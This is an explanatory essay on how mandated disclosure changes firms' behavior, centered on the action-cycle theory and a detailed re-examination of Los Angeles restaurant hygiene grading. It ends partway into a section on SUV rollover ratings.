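# When mandated disclosure changes the behavior of the firms that disclose

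## How mandated disclosure is supposed to change the firm that discloses

Mandated disclosure is regulation that makes firms, or public bodies such as schools and water utilities, publish facts they would otherwise keep to themselves. A food company must print the fat content of its cookies on the box. A factory must report how many pounds of toxic chemicals it released last year, and a publicly traded company must file its accounts. Legislators usually want such rules to do more than inform the public. They expect shoppers, neighbors or investors to react to the facts, and the firm to respond by making healthier food or running a cleaner factory.

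The US Congress required accurate labeling of food ingredients in 1906, after journalists had described filthy meatpacking plants. In 1933 and 1934, after the 1929 stock market crash, it required companies that sold stock to the public to report their earnings and liabilities. Mandated disclosure became a mainstream tool of American regulation from the mid-1980s. The economic case for it starts from the fact that sellers know about hidden risks and buyers do not. Journalists, competitors and consumer groups can narrow this gap, but they cannot force a firm to hand over its figures or make all firms report in the same units.

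The most developed account of how disclosure might change the firms that disclose comes from Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran the Transparency Policy Project at Harvard's Kennedy School, and their colleague Elena Fagotto. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) asked whether disclosure policies work. A journal article followed in 2006 and a book in 2007.

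*Full Disclosure*, by Fung, Graham and Weil, named this method targeted transparency and defined it as a legal duty to publish standardized, comparable facts about particular products or practices to a broad audience, for a specific policy purpose. Such a rule has to specify who must publish, which facts, in what format and how often, and what happens to a firm that does not comply. It seldom specifies who is supposed to read the result, and most of the laws examined in the book name no audience more specific than "the public".

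Targeted transparency requires the disclosure of a few facts in order to influence a few choices. It differs from freedom-of-information laws, which let citizens request a government agency's documents and rest on the idea that openness is good in itself. It also differs from warning labels, which give advice ("keep out of reach of children") without the facts behind it.

Workplace safety shows how mandated disclosure differs from fixed standards and taxes, because American governments have tried all three there. Under a fixed standard, an inspector can order a guard on a machine, and the manager knows what to do and whether it is done. Workers' compensation premiums, which rise with an employer's injury record, act as a tax on injuries. The employer may respond however it likes, but it knows that injuries will cost it money. Since 1983 federal rules have also made employers tell workers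 about the hazardous chemicals they handle. These rules neither require safer chemicals nor charge employers who don't use them. What the employer does next depends on what the workers do, and both are free to do nothing. Fung and colleagues call this an ambiguous signal with a discretionary response, and it is why a policy can fail at so many points in their account.

### The action cycle

In 2004, Fung and colleagues described the process as an action cycle with six parts. US nutrition labels, which Congress mandated in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses, can illustrate each part.

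1. The transparency system: Congress requires makers of packaged food to label it.
2. New information: fat, protein and other nutrients appear on every package in one format.
3. The user's perception and calculation: a shopper notices the label, understands it, and weighs it against price and taste.
4. The user's action: the shopper buys a different brand of cookie.
5. The discloser's perception and calculation: the manufacturer sees its sales fall, works out why, and compares the lost revenue with the cost of a new recipe.
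6. The discloser's response: the manufacturer changes the recipe, launches a low-fat line, or leaves things as they are.

Compliance with the law secures only the first two steps. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) sums up the remaining steps by arguing that disclosure works only when users and disclosers both routinely take the information into account in their everyday decisions. The paper calls this the most important condition for success.

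The emphasis on routine comes from the economist Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. People have little time and attention, so they use rules of thumb to reach a decision that is good enough rather than the best possible one. They use a new fact only if they expect it to make the decision noticeably better with little extra effort. This work is the basis for three conditions for users.

The disclosed information must help users get something they already want. It has no value to people who think they know enough or who have no real choice to make. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, though a bad grade might persuade more people to eat at home.

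The disclosed information must also fit how users make decisions, in format, time and place. Car buyers see the fuel-economy sticker on a new car's window while they are deciding whether to buy it. Real estate offices do not display figures on toxic releases, so home buyers do not see them when choosing a home.

Users must also be able to understand the disclosed information. Fung and colleagues report that most American shoppers do not know what "protein", "carbohydrate" or "calorie" means, which limits the effect of even a well-placed label. Understanding varies with schooling, age and command of English, so a rule may help some groups much more than others. One study they cite found that after labels became compulsory, sales of high-fat salad dressing fell more in supermarkets in high-income areas than elsewhere.

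Designers can make disclosures easier to understand with a letter grade or a row of stars, but the rating hides detail and replaces the user's judgment of what matters with an expert's. A simple scale also fails if no decision depends on it. The US government's color-coded terrorism alerts, introduced in 2002, were simple, but Fung and colleagues point out that they specified no particular threat or place and gave people almost nothing to do. When information is hard to simplify, specialists can sometimes interpret it for other people. Stock analysts do this with company accounts, and environmental groups have turned chemical-release data into websites that residents can search by zip code. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung 2013), a later restatement of the theory in the journal *Science*, gives these third parties a larger role and adds that their agendas may not match those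 of the people they claim to represent.

The three conditions for disclosers parallel those for users, except that the firm must learn how its users reacted, because it already knew the facts it disclosed.

For disclosure to change an organization's behavior, people's reaction to the information must affect something the organization cares about. Companies care about profit, market share and reputation, and agencies care about public support and trust. Residents who move away from a polluting factory have acted on the information, but their leaving does not hurt the factory, whereas bad publicity or angry employees might.

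People's response to the disclosure must also reach managers in a form and at a time that let them notice it and act on it. A political candidate may have no way to learn that voters disliked a published list of donors. A school may know that parents want smaller classes but be unable to pay for them.

Managers must then interpret the reaction correctly. A cereal company whose sugary brand is losing sales may blame a rival's advertising when shoppers are responding to the label. Fung and colleagues think such mistakes are fairly common, and cite research showing that many retailers made only basic use of their own sales data.

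### Effects, effectiveness and anticipation

A policy can meet all six conditions and still miss its purpose, so Fung and colleagues separate effects from effectiveness. A disclosure rule has effects if it changes what people or firms do, and it is effective only if that change significantly advances the rule's aim. In their example, if shoppers keep choosing cookies by price and taste, the nutrition label has no effect. If they switch to cookies with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the label has an effect but doesn't help reduce heart disease. It might become effective only if enough shoppers choose cookies low in saturated fat.

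Users of disclosed information can defeat a policy's aim, as disclosers can. American states publish the addresses of released sex offenders so that residents can be careful, but some residents have used them to harass the offenders and, in a few cases, to kill them. Users can also misread the information in ways that affect how firms respond. When factories first reported toxic releases in pounds, journalists ranked the danger by weight and wrote about the "worst polluters". This gave managers a reason to cut the number of pounds released, regardless of how toxic the chemical was or how many people were exposed to it.

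Firms can game disclosure by improving the published figure without improving what it is meant to measure. Some manufacturers lowered their reported releases by changing how they estimated them. The energy company Enron moved losses into entities that did not appear on its balance sheet, so investors stayed pleased with its published earnings until it collapsed in 2001.

In this account, users and disclosers have to act in ways that agree with the policy, but firms don't have to share the government's goals. A food company that removes saturated fat purely to win customers serves public health as well as one that removes it to make people healthier. Transparency is called a "visible hand" for this reason, after Adam Smith's invisible one.

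Firms often respond before users do, although the cycle as drawn puts the firm's response last. Chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out, and food companies launched healthier lines well before the labels became compulsory. In this anticipatory response, managers predict how customers, investors or officials will react and act before they do. Fung and colleagues compare it to deterrence under ordinary regulation, where much of the effect comes from the prospect of a penalty.

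Anticipation explains real cases, but it also makes the theory less strict. If expecting a reaction is enough, a firm may change even though its users never react, and the user conditions then describe what managers believe about users more than what users do. The theory also becomes harder to disprove, because a supporter can attribute almost any early improvement to anticipation. The date of the change and some sign of whom the managers feared would help test that explanation. Disclosure may even change a firm without any audience. Fung and colleagues mention executives who said they had looked at total emissions for the first time once the law made them sign their companies' pollution reports.

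### An illustration in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how quickly the number of customers shrinks between seeing a disclosure and acting on it. A firm has 1,000,000 customers, each worth $20 a year, and a new law requires it to publish an unflattering fact about its product. If 40% of customers see the disclosure, half of those understand it, and a tenth of those who understand it leave, the firm loses 20,000 customers.

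1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 20,000 customers lost

20,000 × $20 = $400,000 lost each year

The firm has reason to fix the product only if it can tell why the 20,000 customers left and the remedy costs less than $400,000 a year. A remedy that would keep them all is worthwhile at $300,000 a year but not at $500,000, even though 200,000 people have read and understood the bad news.

Because the shares are multiplied together, the loss is zero if any one of them is zero. If the disclosure is too technical for anyone to understand, the firm loses no customers, even if the disclosure reaches 100% of them instead of 40%. The same is true if customers understand it perfectly but have no other supplier. Smaller weaknesses also compound. If each of the three shares is halved, the loss falls to an eighth of its original size, or $50,000.

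The process can also fail on the firm's side, if managers cannot tell these 20,000 from the customers who leave every year over price or poor service. The firm still loses its $400,000 but has no reason to connect the loss with the hazard, so it may cut its prices and leave the product unchanged.

With the same figures, a firm has a reason to game the disclosure if spending $50,000 on a more flattering way of measuring would keep as many customers as the $300,000 remedy. Managers may also overreact to losses they anticipate. If they expect 30% of the informed customers to leave when only 10% would, they foresee a loss of $1.2 million and may pay for a remedy that the actual loss would not justify.

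This calculation counts only customers. A regulator who can refuse a merger, or a newspaper that can damage a brand, has more influence on the firm than one reader among a million.

### How the authors graded eight US systems

The book tests this account on eight American disclosure systems. It rates how far the information had become embedded among users and among disclosers, then compares those ratings with other researchers' findings about results. A system is "highly effective" if it significantly changed the behavior of most users and disclosers in the intended direction, "moderately effective" if it changed the behavior of a substantial portion of them but with gaps or unintended consequences, and "ineffective" if behavior did not change appreciably or changed in some other direction. The table gives the book's ratings.

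| Disclosure system | Embedded in users' decisions | Embedded in disclosers' decisions | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company financial reports | High | High | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades, Los Angeles County | High | High | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending data | Moderate to high, through third parties | High during mergers, otherwise low | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | High for some shoppers, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
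| Toxic release reports | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Workplace chemical hazards | Low for workers, moderate for firms choosing suppliers | Low toward workers, moderate toward business customers | Moderately effective |
| Surgery report cards, New York and Pennsylvania | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Notice of plant closings and mass layoffs | Low | Low | Ineffective |

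Fung and colleagues conclude that the outcomes fit their expectations well, and they do at the two ends of the table, but less so in the middle. Home buyers, job seekers and most investors ignored the toxic release figures, yet reported releases fell substantially and the system was rated "moderately effective". Fung and colleagues attribute this to members of Congress and federal regulators, who had wanted such data for years and used them at once, and to companies with national reputations, which feared what would follow. This explanation is plausible, but it meets the two-sided condition only if a small group of officials can stand in for the public that the reports were nominally for.

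### Objections to the method

Fung and colleagues both judged how embedded each system was and used the existing research to grade its results. Someone who already believes that restaurants cleaned up their kitchens will find it easy to see hygiene grades as deeply embedded in restaurant management. The ratings are also inconsistent. In 2004 Fung and colleagues called nutrition information strongly embedded in food companies' decisions, but in the book they called it moderately embedded. The book also describes mortgage data as "only moderately embedded" in users' decisions and, some twenty pages later, as "highly embedded." Differences of this size would not overturn the table, but they suggest that a second team working from the same files might fill in several cells differently.

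The grades for effectiveness come from a survey of published evaluations. The book lists these evaluations system by system, so a reader can check each grade against the studies behind it.

Eight cases are also very few for testing a theory with three conditions on each side and a further requirement that actions match the policy's aim. Several conditions tend to hold or fail together, so the table cannot show which of them mattered. The eight were not chosen at random from the book's eighteen systems, but were picked as mature systems with strong public mandates and existing research. Newer or weakly enforced rules may work differently, and some disclosure systems weaken with age while others grow stronger.

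A footnote in the 2004 paper describes the literature on effectiveness as "variable". Some researchers followed both users and disclosers, while others studied only one link, such as whether firms complied or whether readers understood. Fung and colleagues describe the findings on surgery report cards as "limited and inconsistent". They write that New York's system may have been moderately effective, but their table lists it, along with Pennsylvania's, as a failure.

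The sharpest criticism came from Clifford Winston, an economist at the Brookings Institution. Winston (2008), in *The Efficacy of Information Policy*, reviewed the book for the *Journal of Economic Literature* and found no persuasive evidence that any of the eight systems had been effective. He wrote that the book gave no quantitative basis for calling an intervention a success, and only anecdotes, such as Enron, to show that there had been a serious information problem to solve.

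He examined each of the three "highly effective" systems, starting with financial reporting. Several studies found that average stock returns hardly changed after the 1933 law, perhaps because the New York Stock Exchange already demanded similar information. A study of the 1964 extension to large firms traded outside the exchanges found that shareholders valued the new disclosures, but it could not rule out that managers lost as much as shareholders gained.

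Winston noted that the gap in home ownership between white and minority families shrank by only two percentage points between 1989 and 1998, and that the published mortgage data lacked the credit histories needed to show discrimination. He also noted that the fall in hospital admissions in Los Angeles might owe little to the restaurant grades, because foodborne illness was falling across the country in the same years, after a deadly E. coli outbreak in 1993 and new safety checks in meat plants. Later researchers reexamined the Los Angeles data.

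For the systems in the middle of the table, he argued that advertising by makers of healthier food, higher wages for dangerous jobs, and workers' compensation had probably done as much as disclosure or more. He thought a charge on emissions would cut pollution more efficiently than a list of emitters. He concluded that government information policies amount to "weak solutions in search of a problem" and advised policymakers to treat most alleged information problems with benign neglect.

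This dispute is partly about standards. Winston asks whether a policy left people better off once all gains and losses are counted. Fung and colleagues ask whether behavior moved significantly toward the policy's aim, which is a lower standard that a system could meet while failing Winston's. The two sides also interpret the same studies differently. Both cite work by Raphael Bostic and Brian Surette on minority home ownership. Winston concludes from it that falling interest rates could explain the gains, while Fung and colleagues report that Bostic and Surette credit fair-lending laws along with low rates and a good economy. Neither reading isolates the effect of the published data.

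Winston is right that the evidence for the successes lacks a proper comparison with what would have happened anyway, but most of his alternative explanations lack one too. He shows only that a national trend could account for the Los Angeles result. His case against surgery report cards rests largely on the assumption that malpractice suits already keep surgeons careful. He finds no persuasive evidence that disclosure works, but there are few studies to draw on, so his finding doesn't show that disclosure does nothing, and he calls for more research.

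He also describes a situation in which a mandate might well help. A fast-food chain that advertised its kitchens as safer than its rivals' would invite retaliation and frighten customers away from the whole industry, so every chain keeps quiet, even those that would gladly publish. A rule requiring them all to report in the same credible form removes this problem. This is close to the authors' own point that only a government can compel comparable figures from everyone at once.

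In their 2013 article in *Science*, Weil and colleagues address the argument that market pressure makes mandates mostly unnecessary, though they do not mention Winston's review. They reply that firms publish too little when disclosure costs them more than it earns them, and that buyers often lack the baseline knowledge to compare products. They still describe some rating systems as highly effective, citing the original restaurant study.

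They also concede that many policies fail and that a useless mandate can be expensive. They advise governments to use something other than disclosure when nobody agrees on a measure or the risk can't be explained clearly. They add that a ban may be better when uneven responses would leave people exposed to an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food. On obesity, they write that little is known about whether posting calorie counts, as some governments do, works better than taxing or banning products, as others do.

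## Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County seems to be the clearest example of the action cycle among the three systems that Fung and colleagues rated highly effective. It began when a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three evenings in November 1997. A month later, the county's board of supervisors voted unanimously to require restaurants to show customers their health inspection results, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998.

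For years the county had inspected each restaurant about twice a year, but customers did not see the results. An inspector started from 100 points and took off a set number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a working but dirty toilet. The new rule required restaurants to post the result on a card in the front window. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while a restaurant that scored below 70 had to show its numerical score.

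This arrangement seemed to satisfy every condition of the action cycle. People who fear food poisoning see the card at the door, while they are choosing where to eat, and can usually walk on to another restaurant. The owner soon notices empty tables, cares about them, and can fix most of the faults on the inspector's list. Customers reward a cleaner kitchen, which is also what the county wants. Because a public inspector awards the grade, the owner cannot simply choose a more flattering way to measure cleanliness.

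### Scores, revenue and hospital admissions

The evidence that the cycle had worked came from the economists Jin and Leslie (2003). In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, they combined the county's inspection records for 1996 to 1998, confidential sales-tax records of individual restaurants' quarterly revenue, and California hospital admission records from 1995 to 1999.

Jin and Leslie made use of the display rule's staggered adoption. It applied at once in the parts of the county outside any city, but each of the 88 cities had to adopt it separately. In the first quarter of 1998 fewer than 5% of restaurants were in places that had adopted it, and by the end of the year 80% were. In cities that had not adopted it, inspectors issued the same card, but owners could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie found no link between a city's adoption date and the kind of restaurants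 it had, so they attributed the delays to bureaucracy. Inspectors also arrived at random times, so for much of 1998 some restaurants had cards while similar ones did not yet have them.

The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, but much of the increase came from changes in scoring. A revision in July 1997 removed the inspector's overall impression from the score and added about eight points, and a smaller one in March 1998 added about two. After allowing for both, Jin and Leslie estimated that grading raised scores by 4.4 points where restaurants had to display their grades and by 3.25 points where display was optional.

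Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Where display was optional, Jin and Leslie detected no reliable difference between the grades. They suggest that customers took a missing grade card to mean that the inspector had not yet visited.

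Scores could have risen without kitchens getting cleaner, because an inspector who knows that a B will drive customers away may grade more leniently. Jin and Leslie therefore used the hospital records to check whether hygiene had improved. In 1998, admissions for digestive illnesses that nearly always come from food fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using their full statistical model, they attributed a fall of about 20% to mandatory grade cards.

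Illness might also have fallen because diners had moved to restaurants that were already clean. Jin and Leslie tested this by tracking the revenue of restaurants in the upper, middle and lower parts of the score range. They concluded that the shift in customers was too small to account for the fall in illness, and inferred that restaurants had become safer.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that later researchers traced. New York City budgeted $3.2 million to introduce grades, increasing spending on its food safety program by about 19%.

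### How the comparison works

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit grading with the effects of anything else that changed in 1998. Economists deal with this by subtracting the change in a place without the policy, a method called difference-in-differences. A triple difference also subtracts the same comparison for an outcome that the policy should not affect. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers and appendicitis, as that outcome.

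Suppose foodborne admissions in a county with grading fall from 400 to 300, and the other changes are as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Change in admissions | County with grading | Rest of the state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −25% | −10% | −15 points |
| Other digestive disorders | −3% | −1% | −2 points |
| Triple difference | | | −13 points |

The first row removes whatever reduced foodborne illness throughout the state. The second removes whatever reduced admissions of all kinds in that county, such as a hospital closing. The remaining 13 points count as the effect of grading.

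This holds only if the county and the rest of the state would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Suppose 60 of the 400 earlier admissions came from a local outbreak that would have ended anyway. Without them, the county's admissions would have fallen about 12%, from 340 to 300. The difference in the first row would shrink to about two points, and the triple difference would disappear.

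Winston objected that foodborne illness was falling across the whole country at the time. The comparison with the rest of California largely addresses this objection, because a national decline would lower hospital admissions in both places. But it doesn't rule out a cause that affected only Los Angeles and its surroundings.

### The salmonella outbreak

About 15 years later, a team that had expected to build on the hospital result became the first to re-examine it. While planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding King County, they noticed that foodborne hospital admissions are so rare and erratic that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They wanted to know why such a fall had been detectable in Los Angeles. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, first reproduced the original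 estimate from the same years of data. They then extended the hospital records to 1983–2009 and added the foodborne illness cases that California doctors and laboratories must report, which far outnumber hospital admissions. In the late 1990s Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella and 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases.

The longer record shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It peaked in Southern California around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data began, and largely spared the north. A single large egg ranch appears to have been the main source. Health officials in five counties warned the public about raw eggs, and egg producers introduced testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Salmonella then declined for years across the region and was still falling when grading began.

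Neighboring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not grade restaurants. Its salmonella rate was almost identical to Los Angeles's in 1997, and fell twice as fast as Los Angeles's in the year Los Angeles introduced grading.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
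| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues next ran a placebo test, which applies a method to a place where the policy did not change and should therefore show no effect. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the rest of Southern California as if grading had begun there in 1998. No county there changed its grading in those years. San Diego and Riverside had graded restaurants for decades, and others, such as Orange, had no grades. Yet the estimated effect of compulsory display in these counties was −0.28 in logarithms (a fall of about 24%), nearly as large as the −0.31 (about 27%) in Los Angeles.

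### The missing interaction term

Ho and colleagues also found a fault in the model. A triple difference needs a separate trend for each type of illness in the comparison area. Jin and Leslie's equation left out the interaction term that allows this, so foodborne illness and other digestive disorders shared a single trend there.

With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the consequences are easy to follow. Between the years before grading and the years after it, the logarithm of foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 both in Los Angeles and in the counties around it. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the other counties. A full triple difference therefore comes out close to zero:

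(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

Jin and Leslie's equation replaces the surrounding counties' two opposite trends with their average, −0.05. Los Angeles then seems to have had an unusual fall in foodborne illness and an unusual rise in everything else, and the equation adds the two gaps together:

(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29

Almost all of this "effect" comes from assuming that two kinds of illness followed the same trend when they moved in opposite directions. The assumption also made the estimates look more precise than they were. In simulations, it produced a significant effect where there was none in 22% to 51% of cases, depending on the years covered, when the rate should have been 5%.

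Restoring the term does not by itself overturn the original result. With the same comparison to the rest of California, and the same years and diseases, the estimated reduction for compulsory display is still about 18%. The reduction disappears when the comparison also accounts for the outbreak, which Ho and colleagues did in two ways. One was to compare Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. The other was to add campylobacter, the most common foodborne bacterium after salmonella, to the list of illnesses, so that salmonella made up less of the total.

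The corrected comparison with Southern California gives an estimate of zero, but the hospital data are so erratic that the margin of error includes a reduction in illness of 10% or 15%. Grading may therefore have had a modest benefit, although the data no longer support the claim of a 20% reduction.

### The reply and the response to it

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal. They maintained that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. The decline was pronounced compared with the center and north of the state, but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested this might be because the benefits of grading had spilled over into neighboring counties. If so, those counties are a poor comparison, because the policy had changed them too.

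*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) reports that Jin and Leslie agreed that results with the missing term were "more trustworthy". It says they also acknowledged that media attention, political pressure, and the county's own scoring system and education efforts might have contributed to the change in Los Angeles.

The remaining dispute is about the spillover. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford, Connecticut, is from New York City, so people eating out across county lines can explain little of it. Any benefit should also have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, because the county had more than 20,000 restaurants and inspectors needed months to issue all the cards. The model instead shows the same drop across the whole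 region in the first quarter of 1998, as part of a decline that had started in 1994. Safer restaurants should also have reduced other infections, but of the major illnesses that doctors must report, only salmonella fell unusually fast in Los Angeles around 1998. And if grading protected ten counties, the original study was unsound too, because it counted those counties among the places without the policy.

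Handan-Nader and Ho also repeated Jin and Leslie's new tests with only two more years of data, 1993 and 1994. The estimated reduction relative to northern California was still about 22%, even with the missing term included. But the method requires the two areas to have moved in parallel beforehand, and their admissions had already diverged in 1994, when the outbreak reached one and not the other. Only the rest of Southern California had moved in parallel with Los Angeles, and the effect relative to that region is indistinguishable from zero. The outbreak therefore explains the estimated reduction much better than the grades do.

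The later King County trial did not depend on choosing the right neighboring areas for comparison, because the team introduced grades to different areas in random order. They designed the trial to have an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness. Handan-Nader and Ho report that it found no evidence of a health benefit, though it could have missed an effect well below 20%.

Advocates still use figures from Los Angeles. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a page that urges local policymakers to consider grading, cites a 13.1% decrease in hospital admissions there and improved sanitary conditions in New York City.

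### Inspectors and the A threshold

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customer demand, and wrote that they had no evidence against either. But losing the hospital result affects how to interpret the scores, because Jin and Leslie had used it to show that the rise in scores did not come only from lenient grading.

Jin and Leslie had good reason to worry that inspectors were scoring generously. Before letter grades were introduced, the distribution of scores was a smooth curve. Afterward it had a sharp spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. They thought it far more plausible that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant would otherwise miss an A by a point or two than that restaurants were aiming for 90 and stopping there.

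The spike was still there sixteen years later, in the data Makofske (2017) examined for *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, which covered about 140,000 Los Angeles inspections from October 2014 to September 2016. To distinguish high scores due to careful restaurants from those due to lenient inspectors, Makofske used eleven kinds of violation for which the inspector took off two points if the fault was minor and four if it was major. If a restaurant has already lost eight points and has one such fault, it gets a 90 and an A if the inspector calls the fault minor, but an 88 and a B if the inspector calls it major. If the restaurant has lost only four points, it gets an A either way.

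An impartial inspector would be no more likely to call a violation minor when the restaurant's letter grade depended on it. Makofske found that inspectors were 28% to 40% more likely to choose the smaller deduction in those cases, even though the comparison restaurants were slightly cleaner. This held for all eleven violations, including unwashed hands, which an owner aiming for exactly 90 would have no reason to let an inspector see. He estimated that inspectors raised grades this way in up to 5,921 inspections, about a quarter of those in which they could have.

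That is only 4.2% of all inspections, and at two points each it would raise the county's average score by about a tenth of a point, which is too little to explain the 4.4-point rise in 1998. But Makofske could not count violations that inspectors saw and never wrote down, and his data come from a much later period. This leniency distorts the letter grades more than the average score, because it goes to restaurants that were about to receive a lower grade.

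In 2017 the county tried to make its grades stricter by deducting three more points when an inspector recorded two or more major violations. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, found that inspectors became 46% more likely to record a violation as minor where the new penalty put a restaurant's letter grade at risk. The inspectors most influenced by the letter grade also seemed to be stricter in general, and perhaps more reliable at reporting violations. Removing them to stop this leniency might therefore make inspections worse.

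An A has also become so common that it does little to help diners tell restaurants apart. Six months after grading began, 39.9% of food sellers in Los Angeles had one, according to the trade paper Nation's Restaurant News. By the end of 1998, about 70% of restaurants scored in the A range. In Makofske's data the share was 95%, even though he left out inspections that found no violations. Some of this increase may reflect cleaner kitchens.

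*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) found problems with restaurant grading in other cities too. Grades were inflated in San Diego, where the county has graded restaurants since 1947. In New York, scores varied so much between inspectors that a restaurant's letter could depend on which inspector visited. Ho concluded that this made the grades unreliable and that grading had distorted the use of enforcement resources. Inflation hides real differences between kitchens. Inconsistent scoring can make equally clean kitchens look different, and an owner who receives a B by bad luck has little reason to invest in improvements such as a new refrigerator.

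The Los Angeles page of Fung and colleagues' own Transparency Policy Project reports both of Ho's findings. It also reports a complaint that the rules penalize standard cooking practices in some ethnic cuisines, which would make a low grade an unreliable sign of danger in those restaurants.

### How much of the cycle the evidence supports

The Los Angeles evidence is strongest on how diners reacted. Jin and Leslie compared restaurants that had received cards with others still waiting for an inspector, and the outbreak does not obviously explain why an A restaurant would gain more customers than a nearby B restaurant. However, the estimate comes from a single year, when the cards were new and many restaurants still had a B or a C, so it may not apply well to a county where almost every restaurant has an A.

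The evidence that owners cleaned their kitchens is weaker, though still considerable. After January 1998 inspectors issued a card to every restaurant they visited, so the score analysis has no ungraded group for comparison and depends mainly on timing. Scores had also dipped in November 1997, probably because inspectors became harsher after the television report, and part of the later rise may be a recovery from that dip. The most persuasive evidence is that deductions for faults in the building, such as poor ventilation, bad lighting or walls in disrepair, fell by the equivalent of 19%. An inspector cannot easily overlook a missing ventilation hood that the next inspector will see, so the fall suggests that owners spent money on real improvements. How much of the 4.4 points those improvements account for is unknown.

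It is also unclear how much of the owners' response required a mandate, since scores rose nearly as much where display was optional. Ho and colleagues remark that officials used the study to argue for compulsory cards although it had found little difference between compulsory and optional display. But most cities in Los Angeles County adopted the rule within a year, and owners elsewhere in the county could expect it to reach them, so they may have improved in anticipation. Where no such rule was expected, voluntary disclosure was patchy. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that after Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary grade cards in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to an online grade.

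The evidence does not show that the grades reduced illness. If the policy's aim is fewer cases of food poisoning, Los Angeles has not met Fung and colleagues' own test of effectiveness, though a defender could still base the book's rating of "highly effective" on the revenue and score findings. The outbreak suggests one reason cleaner kitchens might not have been enough. The contamination came from a farm, and a restaurant could earn an A with contaminated eggs in its refrigerator.

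## Rollover ratings for sport utility vehicles

Rollover ratings for new vehicles in the United States largely avoid two difficulties of restaurant grading in Los Angeles, which covered thousands of restaurants and depended partly on inspectors' discretion. A few large manufacturers with skilled engineers build most of the vehicles, and the government runs the tests.

Rollovers are uncommon but deadly. Walz (2005), in *Trends in the Static Stability Factor of Passenger Cars, Light Trucks*, reports that about 3% of passenger-vehicle crashes involved a rollover, but a third of the occupants who died in 2003 were in vehicles that rolled over. The share was 59% among people killed in sport utility vehicles (SUVs), which stand taller than ordinary cars.

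### From the Firestone deaths to a star rating

In 2000 investigators found that failing Firestone tires and the top-heavy design of popular SUVs had together caused rollovers that killed hundreds of motorists. That November Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which directed the government to develop a rollover test, use it on new vehicles and publish the results.

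The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, proposed a star rating for rollover on June 1, 2000, five months before the act. In response to the crisis, Congress made the agency's plan a legal duty and also required a road test. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Rollover Propensities to Improve Auto Safety* is therefore only partly right to describe the ratings as Congress's response to the deaths.

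NHTSA had considered a minimum standard for rollover several times since 1973. *Consumer Information Regulations; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rollover Resistance* (2001), the notice that set up the ratings, explains why the agency had rejected one. A strict standard would have forced manufacturers to redesign nearly all light trucks to be more like cars. Even a milder one would have ruled out certain small pickups and SUVs, without enough predictable benefit to justify the cost. With a rating, manufacturers could still build such vehicles and buyers could still choose them.

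### How two measurements become stars

The rating began with the static stability factor, a measure of how top-heavy a vehicle is. It equals the track width, which is the distance between the centers of the left and right tires, divided by twice the height of the center of gravity. A vehicle with a track width of 60 inches and a center of gravity 26 inches above the ground has a factor of 1.15:

60 ÷ (2 × 26) = 1.15

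If the vehicle were a rigid block sliding sideways, it would start to tip when the sideways force exceeded 1.15 times its weight. Real vehicles tip at a lower force because their tires and suspension flex. Lowering the center of gravity by two inches would raise the factor to 1.25 (60 ÷ 48), while widening the track by two inches would raise it only to 1.19 (62 ÷ 52).

To turn the factor into a probability of rollover, NHTSA compared the rollover rates of different models, using police reports from six states on 226,117 single-vehicle crashes, 45,574 of which ended in a rollover. It adjusted for differences in drivers and roads, such as age, alcohol, darkness and bends, then drew a curve relating the factor to the risk and divided the curve into five bands.

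| Stars | Static stability factor | Chance of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash |
|---|---|---|
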